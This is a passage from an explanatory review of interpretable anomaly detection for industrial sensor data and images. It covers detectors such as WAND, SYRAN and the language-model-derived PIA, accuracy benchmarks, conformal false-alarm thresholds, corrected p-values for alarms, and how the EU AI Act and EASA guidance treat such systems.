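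*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* presents a detector called WAND that can separate them. It compares records along each feature and along 1,024 random directions, each a weighted sum of all the features. In every direction, it measures how far a record is from the median and subtracts the distance expected of the most extreme normal record. If the result is positive, the direction is one of the record's "witnesses". For the thermometers, a direction close to "first minus second" would be a witness, because normal readings hardly vary along it. WAND then gives each feature credit according to its weight in the witnesses and how far the record's value for that feature is from the median.

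In simulated data with 50 to 200 features, WAND detected broken correlations with an AUC of 0.91, while ECOD scored 0.53, almost the same as guessing. However, WAND's explanations were much weaker for these faults. The AUC for ranking the altered features above the others was about 0.98 when each feature was abnormal on its own, but at most 0.68 when only their combination was abnormal. For (2, −2), the explanation attributes the anomaly equally to both thermometers, so the operator still has to find out which one is wrong.

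Whether WAND counts as readable is also debatable. Its formula is short, but each score blends more than a thousand random mixtures, and in the SWaT plant each mixture would combine 51 components. The list of features summarises that calculation, so Rudin's objection to summaries applies to it too.

ECOD's list breaks down its score exactly, but it did badly on the paper's faithfulness test, averaging 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.63 for WAND. The test replaces the top-ranked features with their medians, then puts them back, and tracks the anomaly score. One likely reason for ECOD's low result is that each median reading still adds 0.69 to its anomaly score, so the score can't fall to zero however good the list is. In the tank example, it could fall only to 2.08.

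### Equations as detectors

An equation can describe a combination in a readable form. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (Hossain, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) introduces SYRAN, which searches for formulas that come to about 1 on normal data. To rule out formulas like sin²x + cos²x, which equal 1 for every input, SYRAN also requires that the formulas not come to about 1 on random data.

The team gave SYRAN the orbits of 13 planets and dwarf planets. About 30 per cent of the formulas it found were versions of Kepler's third law,

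T² / a³ ≈ 1,

where T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance, in units of the Earth's. For Mars, 1.88² / 1.52³ is 1.01. If a record gave Mars a three-year orbit, the result would be 2.56. Neither the distance nor the orbit time would look odd alone, but the formula shows that they don't belong together.

On 19 small datasets, an average over 50 such formulas was not significantly worse than the leading alternatives. The best single formula for each dataset did better still, but the researchers picked it using the correct answers. They argue that an expert could pick a good formula by reading the list. That may be harder than it sounds. One formula separated a type of Italian wine from the others perfectly:

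1.0759 / (alcohol − 11.1282) ≈ 1.

This is a roundabout way of expecting an alcohol content of about 12.2, and nothing in it explains why 12.2 should be normal.

In a plant, engineers can often explain why a reading is anomalous. Suppose a tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres and a pump removes 2 cubic metres an hour, with nothing flowing in. The level should fall by about 17 mm a minute. If the sensor stays at 700 mm, an equation comparing the level with the flows shows that the reading should have fallen, which an attribution could not express for the stuck LIT101 sensor. The equation still can't show whether the level sensor or the flow meter is wrong.

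Programs can extract such rules from recorded data. *SRLR* (2025) recovered 15 rules from the SWaT data in about four hours, all of which held throughout the training period. But a rule can only check what sensors measure. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which rules mined from SWaT flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. The others affected parts of the plant without sensors or were too small to distinguish from normal noise. The deep detector that raised the AIT504 alarm also missed more than half of the manipulations, although the two counts aren't directly comparable.

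### Letting a language model write the rules

Deriving good physical rules used to take an expert weeks for each plant, which was one reason to train a neural network instead. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used a language model to derive the rules. The model read a short description of a water network, proposed relations between pumps, pressures and tank levels, and tested each one on a year of normal data. A standard fitting procedure filled in each relation's constants, such as the size of a tank. The finished detector had about twenty equations and ran without the language model. Its score is the largest violation of any equation, so every alarm comes with the equation that caused it.

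The team tested PIA on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 signals and seven test attacks. PIA's F1 score averaged 0.88 when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the equations. The best of six statistical and deep detectors scored 0.50, and an autoencoder scored 0.48. The difference was largest for four attacks that used false readings to hide their effects. PIA's alarm stayed on for 82 to 99 per cent of each of these attacks, while no other detector's was on for more than 36 per cent.

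A plausible reason is that the largest changes in a water network come from daily demand and from pumps switching on and off. A moderate false reading is small compared with these changes, so an autoencoder barely reacts to it. But the pressure a pump adds at a given flow hardly varies from day to day, so the same false reading is large compared with that variation.

Testing against data mattered more for detection than knowledge of the plant. F1 fell by 0.28 when the model wrote equations from the description alone, but was still 0.86 when it had the data without the signal names. The names mattered for explanation, since without them the share of attacks traced to the right component fell from 100 to 71 per cent.

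The 100 per cent figure is a little generous, because the team counted an attack as located if the violated equation involved the attacked component, even though an equation usually involves several components. In one attack, the equation compared the pressures at two neighbouring pumping stations, so an operator would have had to check both. PIA also flagged one attack for only 19 per cent of its duration, because the altered tank level went to a controller while the reported level stayed normal. The evidence comes from one simulated network, and PIA was not compared with a detector that human experts built from the physics. Still, this is the clearest sign so far that a readable detector can beat deep ones on sensor data, and a plant could try the approach in an afternoon.

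### What readability costs in accuracy

For ordinary tables, using a simpler detector sacrifices little accuracy on average. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of 57 datasets, found that none of the detectors trained without labels was statistically better than the others. *ICLAD* (2026) notes that later deep detectors haven't consistently beaten strong older methods on tables.

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, compared 15 detectors on 47 of these datasets. Each learned from half of the normal records. These are some of the average AUCs:

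| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network with random weights | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours (DTE-NP) | 0.863 |
| DenoiserAD, a trained deep detector | 0.863 |
| Kernel density estimator | 0.842 |
| Autoencoder | 0.829 |
| Isolation forest | 0.798 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.748 |

The top entry, the team's own, passes each record through an untrained network and measures the Mahalanobis distance of the result from normal. Training a network evidently adds little on these tables. But a simple detector can still be hard to interpret. The random network turns a record into 512 meaningless numbers, and an isolation forest averages many random decision trees. In tests in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, a list of features read off those trees was no better than guessing. Of the detectors in the table, the nearest-neighbour method is the easiest to question, because an operator can look at the normal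 records it used.

ECOD was not in that comparison. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* tested it on the same 47 datasets under harder conditions, with anomalies mixed into the training data. ECOD averaged 0.744, isolation forest 0.762 and WAND 0.777, and the differences were not statistically significant. Some individual datasets showed much larger gaps. ECOD and WAND both scored 0.99 on the breast-cancer data, but ECOD scored 0.59 and WAND 0.89 on a dataset of spoken vowels. A detector's average score may therefore not predict how well it detects a particular plant's faults.

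For images, however, Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage. On MVTec AD, Yi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.992 for the best detectors, which use networks pre-trained on huge image collections, and 0.929 for an untrained network. On VisA, the scores were 0.982 and 0.873. A variational autoencoder trained only on the products did much worse than the untrained network on both datasets, so much of the advantage comes from pre-training and not from depth alone. Readable rules about pixels would also be of little use, because moving a bottle by a few millimetres changes thousands of pixels. Concept bottlenecks are partly readable, but CONVAD lost accuracy when it had no real defects to learn from.

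Sensor data falls in between, because the columns have names but their normal values change with the weather, the load and the age of the equipment. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) reports that fixed thresholds work well in stable conditions but cause false alarms and miss faults when conditions change. It also finds that railways have adopted few deep detectors, despite good results in controlled tests.

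### A threshold with a guarantee

If only a deep detector is accurate enough, its owner can at least control how often it raises false alarms. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, does this with a set of normal records that the detector didn't train on. The engineer scores these n records, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

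where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 records and a rate of 5 per cent, k is 95. If the next record is also normal and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5 per cent chance of ranking in the top five, which is where a score exceeds the threshold. This argument works for any detector, including a deep network that nobody understands.

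A guaranteed error rate requires that the order of the records makes no difference, which is rarely true in a plant. A false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, which Fung and colleagues aimed for, needs at least 1,999 normal records. SWaT logs that many in 33 minutes, but records from neighbouring seconds are nearly identical, and a threshold set during a calm half-hour could fail throughout a busy one. The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible sets of records. With only 99 records and a target of 5 per cent, an engineer could easily end up with an actual false-alarm rate of 8 per cent.

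More importantly, the guarantee covers only normal inputs. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while missing 95 per cent of faults. When Kauffmann and colleagues smoothed their product photographs, the detector missed far more defects, but the guarantee would still have held because lower scores only make alarms rarer.

### P-values for alarms that have already sounded

*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (Cao, Dang and Vo, 2026) attaches a p-value to each alarm. This is the probability that a normal input would look at least as unusual as the flagged one. But the detector flagged the input because it looked unusual, so an ordinary p-value is almost certain to be small.

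Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A detector that flags anything beyond 2 in either direction will flag 4.55 per cent of them. A reading of 2.1 has an ordinary p-value of 0.036, which seems significant at the usual 5 per cent level. But every flagged reading has a p-value below 0.05, so every false alarm would test as significant.

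The remedy is to compare the reading only with normal readings that would also have been flagged. For a reading of 2.1, the corrected p-value is 0.0357 / 0.0455, or 0.78, which is no evidence of a fault. A reading has to exceed about 3.05 before its corrected p-value falls below 0.05. In this simple case, the correction has the same effect as raising the threshold from 2 to 3.05.

Deep SVDD is harder because its score comes from a network. Cao and colleagues measure how far the flagged input is from the average of some normal reference records, summing the differences across features. They then work out which other distances would also have triggered an alarm. They can do this because a network of ReLU-type units is piecewise linear, which makes the score quadratic on each piece. The p-value compares the actual distance with the others that would have triggered an alarm.

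The corrected test confirmed about 5 per cent of false alarms, as intended, in simulations, on five tables of real data and on five MVTec AD categories, while an ordinary test confirmed far more. If the detector flags 5 per cent of normal inputs, about 0.25 per cent of normal inputs would be both flagged and confirmed. The team describes the image experiments, which used small grey patches of the photographs, as a proof of concept.

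The guarantee holds only if the detector and its threshold stay fixed, the reference records are independent and normal, and every normal input is the same underlying pattern plus Gaussian noise. The last condition suits photographs of plain tile better than readings from a plant that runs either pump A or pump B, because the plant has at least two normal patterns. The method also doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind most large language models.

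Cao and colleagues warn that the p-value is not the probability that an alarm is real, because that probability also depends on how common faults are. A p-value also doesn't identify the cause of an alarm. A very low p-value for the AIT504 alarm would have given the operator a reason to take it seriously, but no indication of where to look.

### What regulators ask for

For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly (Article 13), but it doesn't require readable models or any particular kind of explanation. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and override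 or stop it. The instructions could include a false-alarm guarantee, but that wouldn't help an operator interpret a particular alarm.

Whether these duties apply to a detector depends on its purpose. The high-risk list includes safety components used in road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, but excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A detector that protects a water supply from equipment faults would therefore probably be high-risk, while the same detector sold only to catch hackers probably would not. Yet a single reading can be consistent with either a fault or an attack, as the AIT504 case shows. The Act also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so these duties would not apply to a fixed temperature limit.

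The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, except in critical infrastructure.

The Act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning is more specific about explanation. It distinguishes what engineers and accident investigators need from what pilots and controllers need while they work. Explanations for pilots and controllers should be understandable, relevant and early enough to act on. Under the guidance, designers should also monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the conditions it was built for, a task that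 suits an anomaly detector. If that monitor itself uses machine learning, a pilot may also need an explanation of its alarm and have only seconds to read it.
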